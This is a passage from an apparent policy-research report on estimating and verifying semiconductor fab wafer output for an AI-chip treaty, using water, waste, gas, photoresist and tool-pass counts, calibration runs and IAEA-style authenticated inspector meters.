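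Anyone relying on the supply meter would have to account for every other source of water. TSMC took in 22.7 million cubic metres of reclaimed water from treatment plants in 2025, on top of its tap water. The published figure of 153.3 litres per layer seems to leave this out, because dividing 127.1 million cubic metres of tap water by 153.3 litres gives 829 million layers, the same number that the company's electricity figures imply. With reclaimed water included, use would be about 181 litres per layer. TSMC's *Alliance for Water Stewardship (AWS) Report* also lists tanker trucks among its preparations for drought, and a city meter would not record their deliveries.

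### How well TSMC's water use tracks its output

TSMC's water use per layer was 119.9 litres in 2021, 137.3 in 2022, 176.4 in 2023, 161.0 in 2024 and 153.3 in 2025. In 2023, the number of layers fell by a quarter, but tap water use fell by only 3%. TSMC partly blamed its high water use per unit in 2024 on factory utilization that had not yet stabilised in the first half of the year. We would expect this pattern if fabs use much of their water regardless of output.

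New fabs make it harder to estimate output from water use. TSMC says that seven new facilities, many of them still qualifying their processes before production, used about 20% of its tap water in 2025, and that its average without them would have been 122.3 litres per layer. That is almost exactly 80% of the 153.3 litres with them included, so either the new facilities made hardly any wafers, or TSMC subtracted their water but not their wafers. If they made hardly any wafers, they used about 25 million cubic metres of water while producing almost nothing.

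A company-wide average is also a poor guide to a single fab. According to TSMC, Fab 14B used 65.2% less water per layer in 2025 than in 2015, its first year of mass production. In the seventh phase of Fab 14, water use per layer rose by 51% from 2016, that phase's first year. Inspectors who applied Fab 14B's 2015 figure to its 2025 water use would have estimated just over a third of its true output.

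TSMC also publishes the weight of its waste, which includes used acids, solvents and developer. This allows a rough test of whether chemicals track output better than water or electricity. The table shows the results of predicting each year's layers from the previous year's ratio, as before. A positive error means the prediction was too high.

| Year | Error using electricity | Error using tap water | Error using total waste |
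|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | +7% | +15% | +8% |
| 2023 | +46% | +28% | +24% |
| 2024 | −8% | −9% | −3% |
| 2025 | −6% | −5% | +1% |

Waste was the best indicator in three of the four years and a close second in the other. It is a crude measure because the total includes packaging and sludge from water treatment, and four years of data from one company are limited evidence. The result fits the idea that a fab uses many of its chemicals only when it is processing wafers.

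In *From Silicon Shield to Carbon Lock-in*, Roussilhe, Pirson and colleagues (2022) found that the environmental footprints of 16 Taiwanese electronics manufacturers correlated strongly with production from 2015 to 2020. Water use across the group grew by 6.1% a year. The correlation is weak support for metering, because two quantities that both grow for five years will correlate even if neither helps estimate the other in a given month. Roussilhe and colleagues also warn that company reports often don't clearly distinguish water use from net consumption, so inspectors could not safely compare one company's figures with another's.

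### Gases and the US reporting rule

Fluorinated gases such as CF4 and NF3 are powerful greenhouse gases, and US rules (40 CFR Part 98, Subpart I) require large electronics manufacturers to report how much they emit. To calculate its emissions, a fab has to estimate how much of each gas went to each type of process, which it does using its known wafer passes. Inspectors would do the reverse, estimating wafer passes from measured gas use.

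The fab first calculates its total use of a gas from its stocks, its purchases and the amount that leaves in returned containers. It then divides that total between etching or wafer cleaning and the different kinds of chamber cleaning. eCFR's *Monitoring and QA/QC requirements*, the current text of the rule, lets the fab divide the total with an engineering model based on a count, such as wafer passes or wafer starts. The fab can also measure the gas directly with flow meters and scales.

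Suppose a fab used 10,000 kg of NF3 in a year. Its recipes call for 0.5 grams in each of 2 million etching passes and 6 grams in each of 1.4 million chamber cleans. The model therefore predicts 1,000 kg for etching and 8,400 kg for cleaning, or 9,400 kg in all. Etching accounts for 10.6% of the modelled total, so the fab assigns it 10.6% of the real total, or about 1,060 kg.

Under the rule, the fab also has to show that modelled use differs from actual use by no more than 20% of actual use, rounded to two significant figures. The model in the example is off by 6% and would pass. The comparison has to cover at least 30 days and at most the reporting year. Of the fluorinated gases that the fab must divide up, it has to include the one the fab uses most of by weight. The fab may add a second gas and test the two together.

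The fab must also be running at a representative level during the test, which eCFR defines as at least 50% of installed capacity or at least 70% of the year's average production rate. A model could therefore pass without being tested on a nearly idle fab, where gas that flows while no wafers are being processed would matter most.

If inspectors could estimate output from gas use only to within 20%, gas would give them a rough upper limit. A reading that implied 50,000 wafers would be consistent with anything from 40,000 to 60,000. The tolerance suggests that regulators did not expect an ordinary fab to predict its gas use within a few per cent from records it already kept. Inspectors should not assume that a recipe-based model is much more accurate until someone has tested it.

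But 20% is the largest error the rule allows, and a model that meets it may be off by only 2%. Inspectors could also put their own flow meters on the tools or calibrate each recipe during a witnessed run, which the rule doesn't require, and this might bring the error well below 20%.

They might also do worse, because the fab chooses the test period, supplies both numbers and has no reason under this rule to conceal how many wafers it makes. The test compares totals, so a model that assigns too much gas to etching and too little to cleaning can still pass. Fabs must report the comparison results and the area of silicon they produced to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Those results would be much better evidence of normal accuracy than the tolerance is.

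Chipmakers objected when the agency first proposed wafer passes as the only permitted measure. In comments from 2010, collected by EPA (2015), the industry argued that the mix of recipes in a fab could change daily. One company expected hundreds of recipe changes over the development and production of a single product. Another objection was that one etching pass may cut through several films, each with its own gas needs. Intel described a simpler method for factories with only one or two product lines. The method multiplied the chemical use in each recipe by the number of wafers started, and assumed that real use at each step was proportional to the recipe.

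EPA conceded on the choice of measure but refused to accept "engineering judgment" in place of one, partly because it would have no way to verify such judgments. A treaty inspectorate would have the same reason to refuse. One company's comments are encouraging for inspectors. It said that its mass flow controllers already metered the gas going to its processes, but that it did not record the readings.

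A fab's gas accounts can be wrong even if nobody cheats. Suppliers take back cylinders with some gas, called the heel, still inside. Under the eCFR, a fab can estimate the heel from the level at which it normally changes a cylinder, but it has to weigh the cylinder or measure its pressure if the actual level differs from the normal one by more than 20% (50% for small cylinders). At the end of the year, it counts cylinders in use as full. This causes little error over a year, because the next year starts from the same figure, but it could badly distort the figure for a single month. Inspectors who wanted an upper limit on gas use would weigh these cylinders, or count them as full at the start of the month and empty at the end.

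Measuring a fab's emissions can't replace measuring the gas it uses, because emissions depend heavily on the equipment that destroys the gas. TSMC says that its equipment removes 96% of fluorinated greenhouse gases, so 4% escapes. If the removal rate rose to 97%, emissions would fall by a quarter without any change in gas use or output. Basu Roy and colleagues report that their model matches fabs' measured emissions within 5%, but that doesn't show that it would estimate gas use as accurately.

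The US may also stop collecting this data. EPA proposed in September 2025 to end reporting for 46 categories of emitters, according to its *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). In February 2026 it moved the deadline for the 2025 reports to October 30 and left the rest of the proposal for later. Even if the programme ends, its methods for stocks, heels and model checks would be a useful starting point for a treaty.

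### A photoresist balance for one month

Photoresist suits this kind of accounting best because every lithography pass on a conventional coating machine needs a fresh dose. The following balance uses invented figures for a fab that makes 50,000 wafers in a month with 81 lithography passes each, or 4.05 million passes in total. The operator's column shows what happened, and the other shows what inspectors can confirm.

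| Photoresist (litres) | Operator's account | Inspectors' ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| In stock at the start | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Delivered | +9,200 | +9,200 |
| In stock at the end | −2,500 | −2,500 |
| Expired and returned unopened | −150 | −150 |
| Left in empty bottles | −180 | −160 |
| Flushed through pipes or used in tests | −670 | −400 |
| Could have gone onto wafers | 8,100 | 8,390 |

At 2 ml per pass, the operator's 8,100 litres correspond to 4.05 million passes, or exactly 50,000 wafers. Inspectors can't confirm 290 litres of the claimed losses, so they have to assume that this photoresist went onto wafers too. That alone would raise the ceiling to about 51,800 wafers.

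The dose matters more. If the coating machines could produce a good film with 1.8 ml, inspectors would have to use that figure, and

ceiling = 8,390 litres ÷ (0.0018 litres × 81) ≈ 57,500 wafers.

That leaves slack of 7,500 wafers a month, or 15% of output. TSMC adjusts tool settings to reduce its use of raw materials, so the dose could fall after a witnessed calibration run.

Stocks could cause an even larger error if inspectors looked only at deliveries. An operator who used 2,000 litres of stored photoresist would have enough for another 12,300 wafers without ordering more. Over a year, that amount would be less than 2% of consumption, which is a good reason to keep annual accounts as well as monthly ones. Photoresist also expires, so an operator could not build up a reserve indefinitely.

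If a fab reused recovered chemicals, its purchases of new material would understate how much its tools had used, and inspectors would have to count the returned material as another delivery. TSMC works with suppliers to turn waste isopropanol, a cleaning solvent, back into electronics-grade solvent, and began using it in its wafer fabs in 2025. It also recovers TMAH, the active ingredient in common developers. Photoresist is less of a problem because most of each dose spins off the wafer as mixed waste, which a fab could not readily reuse on wafers.

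Inspectors should keep a separate account for each type of photoresist, because EUV and DUV layers need different resists and a surplus of one could hide a shortage of another in a combined total. They would also have to check for EUV resists that a tool deposits from vapour, which would not appear in an account of liquids.

The balance fails if undeclared photoresist enters the fab. At 2 ml per pass, 1,000 extra wafers need 162 litres, or about 43 one-gallon bottles. Inspectors at the gate could easily miss a delivery that small. They would have a better chance of detecting its use at the coating machines, where a pump makes one measured stroke per dose. Counting strokes would give the number of coating passes regardless of the dose or the photoresist's source, as long as inspectors had found every machine.

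## Test wafers, rework and changes of product

Even a perfect count of the passes on every tool would not be a count of chips sold. Fabs run some wafers only to test their tools, repeat steps that went wrong, and work on wafers that will not leave for months. For lithography, the passes in a given period add up as

P = N × L + R + T + E + S + W.

Here N is the number of product wafers finished, and L is the number of passes each one needs. R is the number of repeated passes, T the number on test wafers, E the number on engineering lots, and S the number on wafers the fab later scraps. W is the change in the total number of passes already made on unfinished wafers, which is negative if that total falls.

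To calculate a ceiling, inspectors have to start by setting R, T, E and S to zero, because an operator hiding production would want to exaggerate all four. They can then subtract the passes they confirm.

### Monitor and dummy wafers

A monitor wafer goes through a tool so that engineers can measure the film it receives or count the particles it picks up. A dummy wafer fills an empty slot in a furnace or prepares a chamber for the wafers that follow. Both are non-product wafers, which the fab processes but does not sell.

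The most useful public figures are targets from an industry planning exercise, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). ITRS's *Factory Integration* (2007) and *Factory Integration* (2015) together give three ratios of non-product to product wafers, each for a different kind of count. The last column applies them to a fab that starts 50,000 product wafers a month and holds 150,000 unfinished ones.

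| Ratio to product wafers | Target | Count it affects | In the example fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| New non-product wafers used | Under 12% in 2007, under 9% from 2014 | Blank wafers delivered | 4,500–6,000 a month |
| Non-product wafers on the fab floor | 23% in 2015, 10% by 2025 | Unfinished stock | 15,000–34,500 at any time |
| Moves of non-product wafers | Under 5% from 2015 | Tool passes | Up to 2,500 wafers' worth a month |

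Every product wafer starts as a blank, but an operator could evade a count of blank wafer deliveries by ordering blanks for testing and making chips on them. Semiconductor Digest's *ISMI targets non-product wafer reduction* (2008) describes non-product wafers as almost equal in quality to production wafers. At the 9% target, an operator could divert 4,500 wafers a month, or about 270,000 H100-size dies. The operator would still need wafers for real tests, but fabs already recycle these internally or send them out for reclaiming, and could do more of both.

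Test wafers affect tool counts less, because the ratio for moves is much lower. They probably affect lithography counts least, since a monitor wafer that checks a furnace doesn't need to go through a scanner. However, the 5% target is based on tools running at their planned utilization. If a fab is half empty and still tests its tools on the same schedule, the ratio doubles.

Inspectors can't subtract a standard allowance for testing either, because fabs can test less when they need the capacity. FabTime reports that during the 2021 chip shortage, Jose Garcia of the chipmaker Maxim Integrated said engineers find better ways of working in a supply crunch, such as running fewer qualification tests. An operator could do the same and use the freed tool time to make undeclared wafers.

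Even an honest operator might struggle to account for every test wafer. In 2008, according to Semiconductor Digest, fabs tracked product wafers individually but moved non-product wafers by hand, with minimal tracking. IRDS's *Factory Integration* (2023) still lists reducing the use of non-product wafers as a challenge and says that information about them "needs to be made visible". The 2015 edition of the roadmap that IRDS succeeded has a nearly identical sentence, so the 2023 wording is weak evidence of what fabs do now.

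### Rework, engineering lots and scrap

Rework means stripping the resist from a badly printed wafer and repeating the lithography step. *An integrated dispatching rule with on‐line rework consideration in wafer fabrication* (Hsu, Sha and Chang, 2009) states that fabs allow it only in lithography. Once a tool has etched the film underneath, the fab can't easily undo the mistake. Rework therefore mainly involves the scanners and coating machines, where inspectors would most like an exact count.

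Fabs rarely publish their rework rates. FabTime gives a worked example in which a tool spends two of its 12 processing hours on rework, but the numbers illustrate a formula and are not typical values. Each 1% of extra passes would raise the example fab's ceiling by 500 wafers.

Rework has a recognisable pattern. Usually only part of a lot fails inspection, and the fab splits those wafers off as a "child" lot that repeats a few steps while the rest wait or go ahead. Inspectors with a counter for each mask would see a handful of wafers return to the same mask soon after their first pass, whereas an undeclared product wafer would have to go through every mask in its set. Because some layers are easier to print than others, the count from the mask with the fewest repeats would give an upper limit on output that rework hardly affects. If the fab repeated 2% of passes on average but only 0.5% on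 its easiest layer, the upper limit from that layer would be 0.5% too high.

Engineering lots are harder to separate from production. Engineers use them to try out a new design or a change to a recipe, and the wafers may go through the whole sequence. In *SMT2020*, a set of simulated fabs for researchers, Kopp, Hassoun and colleagues built two of the four models around engineering lots. In some experiments, engineers split an ordinary lot, treat its wafers differently at one step and then put the lot back together. Those wafers can still become saleable chips. A treaty should count any finished engineering wafer as output unless inspectors saw the fab destroy it.

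A scrapped wafer uses only the passes it received before the fab scrapped it. If the example fab scrapped 500 wafers a month after 40 passes each, it would use 20,000 passes on them, enough for about 250 finished wafers. Inspectors could confirm this by examining the scrap before it left. They would need to look closely, because an operator could send out good wafers as scrap meant for reuse. TSMC, for example, arranges for scrapped wafers to be remade into dummy dies, pieces of silicon that strengthen a chip package, and as of December 2025 expected to use them in three of its packaging plants.

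### New and mature processes

All of these shares are likely to be higher while a process is new. The 2007 roadmap set a target of 13 weeks from the arrival of the first tool in a new fab to the first wafer completing the full process. It allowed 12 weeks to move a working fab to the next generation, with about 80% of the equipment staying in place. During those weeks, the fab would finish few or no wafers on the new process.

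Research can still take up much of the scanners' time after that. In *Assessing EUV Wafer Output*, Chen (2023) tried to estimate the wafer output of the world's EUV scanners from ASML's exposure totals. In late 2022 the average scanner exposed 904 wafers a day, or fewer than 40 an hour, although reported speeds were 120 to 180 an hour. Chen considered several explanations, including long idle periods and heavy use for research.

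In one scenario, Chen assumed that scanners spent 20% of their time on production and 20% on research, and calculated an output of about 933,000 wafers a month. In another, they spent 5.3% on production and 28% on research, and output was about 247,000, a figure Chen chose to match TSMC's reported volumes. Neither figure is reliable. At the speeds Chen assumes, the first scenario would require nearly 1,200 exposures per scanner a day. The two estimates differ by a factor of almost four, mainly because Chen, as an outsider, had to guess how much of the activity was production.

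### Changes in the product mix

A million EUV passes could produce 50,000 wafers that need 20 passes each, or about 83,000 that need 12. Inspectors who know only the total would have to use 83,000 as the upper limit.

A second count can narrow this a great deal. Suppose the fab makes only these two products, and each wafer of either goes once through a mask for the layer that forms the transistor gates. If the gate masks log 60,000 passes, then with *a* wafers of the first product and *b* of the second,

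20a + 12b = 1,000,000

a + b = 60,000.

The only solution is 35,000 wafers of the first product and 25,000 of the second. If the fab also made a third product needing 16 passes, the total would still be 60,000, but the number of 20-pass wafers could be anywhere from 10,000 to 35,000. Inspectors generally need as many independent counts as there are products, and a fab may make dozens.

Grouping passes by process takes fewer counters. If 700,000 of the passes belong to a process whose designs need 18 to 20 passes per wafer, and the other 300,000 to one whose designs need 12 to 14, the fab made between 56,400 and 63,900 wafers. That range is much narrower than 50,000 to 83,000.

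To group passes this way, inspectors need to know which process each pass belongs to. IRDS lists recipe, product and wafer identifiers among the key data that should accompany a tool's activity, so the information may already exist, but the operator assigns those identifiers. The operator could lower the ceiling by about 2,800 wafers by relabelling 100,000 passes from the second process as the first. Labels on wafer boxes would be even less reliable if fabs begin to mix products within a lot, which ITRS described in 2015 as rare but likely to spread.

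A change of product mix can also change how many wafers the tools can process. According to the 2007 edition of the ITRS, a fab making few products loses about 5% of its capacity to setups and part-filled batches, while one making many small lots can lose 15%. An operator who dropped the small orders could therefore get up to 12% more output from the same tools. Inspectors who had measured wafers per tool-hour under the old mix would then underestimate the fab's maximum output.

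### Total wafers and AI chips

Knowing the total number of wafers doesn't tell inspectors how many were for AI chips. The difficulty, which we can call the identification problem, follows from three premises:

1. Counters and utility meters record processing, such as passes, working hours, electricity and chemicals.
2. A fab can make AI chips and other chips on the same process, and a wafer of either then needs nearly the same processing.
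3. If two products would give nearly the same readings, the readings can't show how many of each the fab made.

Meters can therefore limit the total number of wafers made on a process, but not the number of AI chips among them.

Suppose an operator truthfully declares 50,000 wafers a month but says that 10,000 carry AI chips when 20,000 do. At 60 dies a wafer, the false declaration hides 600,000 AI dies a month, and every meter reading would still be consistent with it. To set a safe upper limit, inspectors would have to assume that all 50,000 wafers carried AI chips. That would give 3 million AI dies a month, five times the declared 600,000.

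The second premise doesn't hold everywhere. A limit on wafers would also be a limit on AI chips if a fab made only AI chips, or reserved one process for them. Inspectors could not count on this, because processors for phones and personal computers come from the same process generations as many AI chips.

AI chips have large dies and may need a different number of layers from other chips, but layer counts help to identify them only if the difference is big. If an AI chip needed 84 passes and a phone chip 81, secretly replacing 10,000 phone wafers with AI wafers would add 30,000 passes to a total of about 4 million. Ordinary variation in rework could hide this 0.7% increase. An operator could also remove the difference by running the phone wafers through a few unnecessary passes.

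Die size affects how far the scanner's stage moves between fields, but several small dies can share a field, so different designs can produce similar distances. If an H100-size die is 26 mm wide, it is about 31.3 mm tall, and four dies of 13 by 15.65 mm would fill a field of exactly the same size. Inspectors could use motion sensors to distinguish many designs and detect when a new one appeared, but not to establish what it was for. An operator who knew about the sensors could also choose a layout that matched the stage movements of another design.

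Inspecting the finished wafers would work better. A wafer with 60 large dies looks different from one with several hundred small ones, even without a microscope. In the example above, a random sample of 100 finished wafers should contain about 20 with AI chips if the declaration is true and about 40 if it is false, a difference far too large to put down to chance. Smaller frauds are much harder to catch. If the operator hid only 500 AI wafers among the 50,000, the share would rise from 20% to 21%, and inspectors would have to examine more than 10,000 wafers for a 90% chance of noticing. They would also have to look more closely at the design to recognize AI processors built from several small dies.

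### The delay between activity and output

The change in unfinished stock, W in the equation above, can make an honest declaration look false. Fabs measure a wafer's production time in days per mask layer. The ITRS target for 2025 was 1.26 days per layer, or 102 days for a chip with 81 masks. The large fab that Patel and Ahmad describe seems to be faster, since its stock of unfinished wafers equals two and a half months of output.

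Wafers spend most of that time waiting, so an operator can greatly speed up a few of them. For the most urgent 1% of lots, the roadmap's target was 0.29 days per layer, or about 24 days for 81 masks. Undeclared wafers given that priority could enter and leave the fab between two monthly inspections.

A recent production cut shows how far activity and output can diverge. TrendForce, citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, reports estimates that TSMC's 28 nm wafer starts fell from about 200,000 a month earlier in 2026 to 150,000 in June. For illustration, we assume that the whole cut came on June 1 and that each wafer takes three months to make, with a third of its passes in each month.

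| Month | Wafers started | Output suggested by passes | Wafers finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| June | 150,000 | 183,000 | 200,000 |
| July | 150,000 | 167,000 | 200,000 |
| August | 150,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |

In July, the company would finish 20% more wafers than an estimate based on its passes. Inspectors who ignored the unfinished stock would wrongly accuse it of cheating. Over the full year, the gap would shrink to about 2%.

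When a fab is growing, its tools make more passes than its output requires, and an operator could explain undeclared wafers as a build-up of unfinished stock. Inspectors would have to count the unfinished wafers and check how far through production they were. The example fab's unfinished wafers would fill 6,000 boxes, so inspectors would probably rely on a sample. They would also have to exclude test wafers, which could add another 10% to 23% by the roadmap's targets.

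### From dies to working dies

The last conversion is yield. *Microchip Fabrication*, a textbook, treats chips that fail their specifications separately from wafers lost during processing, and inspectors should do the same to avoid subtracting a loss twice. Yield depends partly on what the seller will accept. Patel and Ahmad note that Nvidia ships every A100 and H100 with about 10% of the chip disabled, which lets it sell many dies that contain defects. An operator could understate yield without changing any meter reading. If 10,000 wafers carry 600,000 AI dies and 80% of the dies work, an operator who reports a yield of 50% can hide 180,000 working chips. To check the reported yield, inspectors could watch the electrical tests or count the rejected dies.

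## Meters that inspectors can trust

The calculations so far assume that the readings are true, but an operator who hides wafers also has a motive to falsify the meters. A reading is independent of the fab only if the fab does not control the sensor, the data path or the coefficient, since controlling any one of them is enough to change the estimate. The data path is everything between the sensor and the inspectors, including cables, storage and software. The coefficient is the number that converts a reading into wafers, such as litres of photoresist per pass or passes per wafer.

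Meters have to be secure against both the fab and the government behind it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, already plans for this. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) reports that experts who search the agency's equipment for weaknesses assume the plant's operator and the host state are working together against the inspectors.

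### Five sources of readings

The table shows who controls each part of five possible sources.

| Source | Sensor | Data path | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fab's own tool logs | Fab | Fab | Fab |
| Tool-maker data | Tool maker, inside the fab | Often the fab's network | Tool maker for top speeds, fab for recipes |
| Utility bills | Utility company | Utility company | Fab |
| Inspector-owned meters | Inspectors | Inspectors | Fab, until inspectors calibrate |
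| Shared meters with authenticated signals | Fab, under the inspectors' seal | Inspectors | Fab, until inspectors calibrate |

The fab's logs meet none of the three criteria, but inspectors can still use them to check for consistency. Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, say that the IAEA may use data from operators' untrusted equipment in this way. The operator has to explain any log that contradicts a trusted meter, but inspectors learn little when the two agree, because a careful cheat would make them agree.

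Utility bills seem more trustworthy than the fab's own logs if the power company is independent of the state, because the company owns the meter and wants to be paid for every kilowatt-hour. If the state owns or directs the company, its bills are no more independent than the logs. Inspectors could install their own meter on the same line at little cost.

Money and access can fix the sensor and the data path, but the coefficient, here the volume of photoresist used per pass, is harder to fix. Suppose inspectors confirmed the 8,100 litres in the earlier photoresist balance with a perfect flow meter of their own. The fab made about 45,500 wafers if each pass used 2.2 ml, but about 55,600 if each used 1.8 ml. If inspectors have to ask the operator which volume per pass is right, the operator can still determine their estimate.

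This is another reason to prefer counts to consumption. Each load that a sensor on a loading robot counts is one wafer, so inspectors don't need to ask the fab for a coefficient. They still need the minimum number of passes per wafer, but they can check that against the masks. For resist, gas, water and electricity, they have to measure the coefficient themselves.

### A witnessed calibration run

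Inspectors would use a witnessed calibration run to measure what a known number of wafers consumes. They would first record which tools, recipes and software versions are in use, then pick the lots at random, count wafers in and out of each tool, and read the meters before and after. They would also take readings with the tool idle, to separate base load from the consumption each additional wafer adds. They would follow at least some of the wafers to the electrical test, because an operator could otherwise demonstrate a wasteful recipe that makes no working chips.

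The number of wafers depends on how much consumption varies. If *s* is the standard deviation from one wafer to the next and *d* is the error that inspectors will accept, both in per cent, then for 95% confidence they need

n = (1.96 × s / d)².

If wafers vary by 5% and the acceptable error is 1%, inspectors need about 96 wafers, or four boxes. Halving the error takes four times as many. But wafers in one lot share the same conditions, so the variation between lots may matter more. If lots differ by 3%, inspectors need 35 lots, or 875 wafers. The 5% and 3% variations are assumptions for illustration.

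Thirty-five lots is a small number for a large fab. At 50,000 wafers a month, about 67 lots a day go through each step, so inspectors could measure every step in parallel instead of following one lot for three months. Measuring would take longer in a fab with 100 designs, because each design would average 20 lots a month and 35 lots would take nearly two months.

Calibrating the whole fab's electricity is much harder, because inspectors have to change output to see how consumption responds. If the fab alternates between a week at full output and a week at 80%, and base load is 60% of consumption at full output, consumption falls by 8% in the second week. If weather and other disturbances move each week's total by 1%, inspectors can estimate marginal consumption from one pair of weeks with a standard error of about 18%. No operator would volunteer to continue until the error fell to 5%, because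 that would take 13 pairs, or half a year, and the fab would lose more than two weeks of output.

Data from more wafers will reduce some errors but not others. The IAEA's safeguards glossary distinguishes random error, which shrinks as measurements accumulate, from systematic error, which stays the same however often inspectors repeat the measurements. A flow meter that always reads 2% high has a systematic error. This error cancels out if the same meter is used for both calibration and monitoring, but not if someone replaces the meter after calibration.

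The operator's behaviour during the run can introduce a systematic error that does not cancel out. Even honest staff may work differently in front of inspectors, running tools more slowly or adding test wafers. A dishonest operator would want the run to look wasteful. If coating machines used 2.2 ml of resist per pass during the run and 1.8 ml afterwards, the resist for 50,000 declared wafers would be enough for about 61,100.

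Another problem is that a run measures what the fab used, but a ceiling on output has to be calculated from the least it could have used. To find that minimum, inspectors would have to ask for trials at lower and lower doses until the film failed, or get the figure from someone other than the operator.

Inspectors could fix some of this by metering both litres of resist and pump strokes, which would let them calculate the dose every day. A drop from 2.2 to 1.8 ml would then be obvious. At some nuclear fuel plants, operators file "mailbox" declarations of their operating data in near real time, and IAEA inspectors come at short notice on random dates to check them. A fab could likewise file its recipe settings daily, and inspectors could arrive without warning. If the fab filed false settings on a fifth of days, and inspectors would recognise a false filing whenever they checked one, 12 random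 visits would have a 93% chance (1 − 0.8¹²) of catching it. An operator can change a setting while an inspector is still putting on a cleanroom suit, so the check should use readings from the hours before the visit.

Inspectors would have to repeat the calibration after any declared change to a recipe or tool, and at intervals in case of undeclared changes. The interval depends on how fast the coefficient drifts. The early efficiency gains of TSMC's 3 nm process work out to about 3.4% a month. At that rate, inspectors who could tolerate a drift of 2% would need to recalibrate every 18 days. At the slower average pace of the 5 nm process, the interval would be about two months.

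Standard IAEA safeguards agreements let inspectors verify "the functioning and calibration of instruments", which covers the meter. A fab inspectorate would also need the right to run tests on the production process.

### Equipment shared with the operator

Fitting separate meters to every tool would be expensive, and fabs already own many of the sensors that inspectors would want. Nuclear inspectors also have to choose between installing their own instruments and using the operator's. The 2011 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* describes a network of 142 neutron detectors that tracks plutonium powder inside a plant. The operator owns the network, and the inspectorate also uses it, with authentication measures to validate the results.

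Authentication covers both the equipment and the data. Inspectors examine the equipment for alterations, then keep it in a sealed enclosure that would show any attempt to open it. The device also adds a cryptographic signature to each reading, so that inspectors can tell whether anyone has changed it. Tolk and colleagues recommend signing the data as close to the sensor as possible, because signed data can travel over ordinary cables and even be stored on the host country's computers. At one plant they describe, the designers had put the electronics far from the sensors and left the cables unprotected, so workers had to retrofit several hundred metres of tamper-indicating conduit. Such work could be much more disruptive in a cleanroom.

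According to Tolk and Zendel, the operator cannot touch shared equipment unless IAEA staff are present, and only the IAEA installs upgrades and software patches. A nuclear plant may accept such severe restrictions for a radiation detector, but a fab could hardly wait for an inspector before repairing a gas controller that production depends on.

One option is to copy the signal from the operator's existing instrument. *Prototype Hardware and Software for the Secure Branching of Facility Instrumentation* (Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, 2014) describes a device that blindly copies the bits from an operator's sensor near the source, before the operator's software processes them. A summary of the same project, *Enhanced Data Authentication System*, sets two conditions: inspectors must have a true and complete copy, and the operator must know that the copying creates no unacceptable risk to operations.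 This approach could suit the mass flow controllers that already meter gas in fab tools. But if the sensor gives a false reading, the copy will be false too, so inspectors would also have to test the sensor. The project's *Field trial of the enhanced data authentication system (EDAS)* presents the copied data as a complement to inspectors' own instruments.

Inspectors also have to control when the operator sees their data. Every meter has some error, and an operator who knew that this month's count was 2% low could lower its declaration to match and hide 1,000 wafers out of 50,000. Tolk and Zendel say inspectors should share no data until the operator has made its declaration. Since 2009 the IAEA has had an automated system that releases shared data only after it receives an encrypted declaration.

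### Unattended meters and gaps in the record

Most fab meters would have to run unattended for months. Before installing an unattended system, the IAEA tests it for at least 90 days, roughly the time between inspectors' visits. These systems store data on site and have backup power for short outages. Where remote links exist, the agency collects data on the equipment's condition every night, so it can find a fault before much of the record is missing. Pass counters would need little storage, since 4 million passes a month at 100 bytes each would take up 400 megabytes.

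When a meter fails, inspectors have to assume that the fab ran at full speed during the missing hours, or their estimate may no longer be a ceiling on output. The number of scanners, which normally gives only a loose ceiling, limits how much such a gap can add. In the example fab, five EUV scanners at top speed could pattern about 1,970 wafers a day, compared with the usual 1,670. A one-day gap in every counter would therefore add about 300 wafers to the monthly ceiling, and a week-long gap would add about 2,100.

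A three-month gap would add 27,300 wafers, enough for 1.6 million H100-size dies, and inspectors would also have to consider whether scanners had come and gone during that time. There is a precedent in Iran's centrifuge manufacturing. The IAEA (2025) reports that after Iran removed the agency's monitoring equipment in June 2022, the agency lost continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges and centrifuge parts Iran had made, and will not be able to restore it. Monitoring can also lapse when the equipment stays in place but isn't serviced. During an earlier dispute, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring*, the devices could not go more than three months without a visit, and Iran had not responded to requests for one.

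Most gaps in the meter readings will be innocent. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, writes that a cheat can pass off an anomaly as a malfunction, but an agreement that treats every fault as a violation will soon collapse. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of steps for attributing an anomaly to error or malice. At a nuclear plant, the final step is to measure the material again. Fab inspectors can't recover chips that have left, but they could recount the unfinished wafers and compare photoresist stocks from before and after the gap. A second meter of a different type would help more, provided no single fault could disable both.

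### How much detail to release

Operators have good reason to resist detailed metering. Fabs now collect tool data for each wafer and, in lithography, for each shot or die, according to an interview published by SEMI. A competitor could use such data to work out the size of a chip, the order and length of its process steps, and which layers the fab has to repeat. Counts for each mask would show how much each customer had ordered. The table shows the trade-off.

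| Data released | What a competitor could learn | What inspectors could do |
|---|---|---|
| Every exposure and recipe step | Layouts, recipes, signs of poor yield | All the checks described so far |
| Daily passes for each mask | Volume of each design | Set ceilings for single products |
| Daily passes for each tool group | Utilization, rough outline of the process | Set a total ceiling and check ratios |
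| Monthly passes for the whole fab | Overall activity | Set a total ceiling |
| Pass or fail | Little beyond the declaration | Test the declaration |

Inspectors can calculate a ceiling on total wafers from the sum of the passes and the minimum passes per wafer, so daily or monthly totals work as well as raw data. Ceilings for individual products require more than totals, but inspectors could calculate them even after replacing each mask's name with a random code. Chipmakers already disguise recipe, lot, layout and yield data for suppliers in a similar way, according to Electronic Design's *11 Myths About Data Sharing*. A very large customer might still be recognisable from its volume.

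A pass/fail device would go further by keeping the detailed counts in a sealed box, comparing them with the declaration, and reporting only "pass" or "fail". The IAEA has used something similar at uranium enrichment plants, where a monitor gives inspectors only "go/no go" information on whether the uranium in a pipe is low-enriched. That is easier to determine than whether a fab made 50,000 wafers or 51,000, because the result doesn't depend on small errors adding up over a month.

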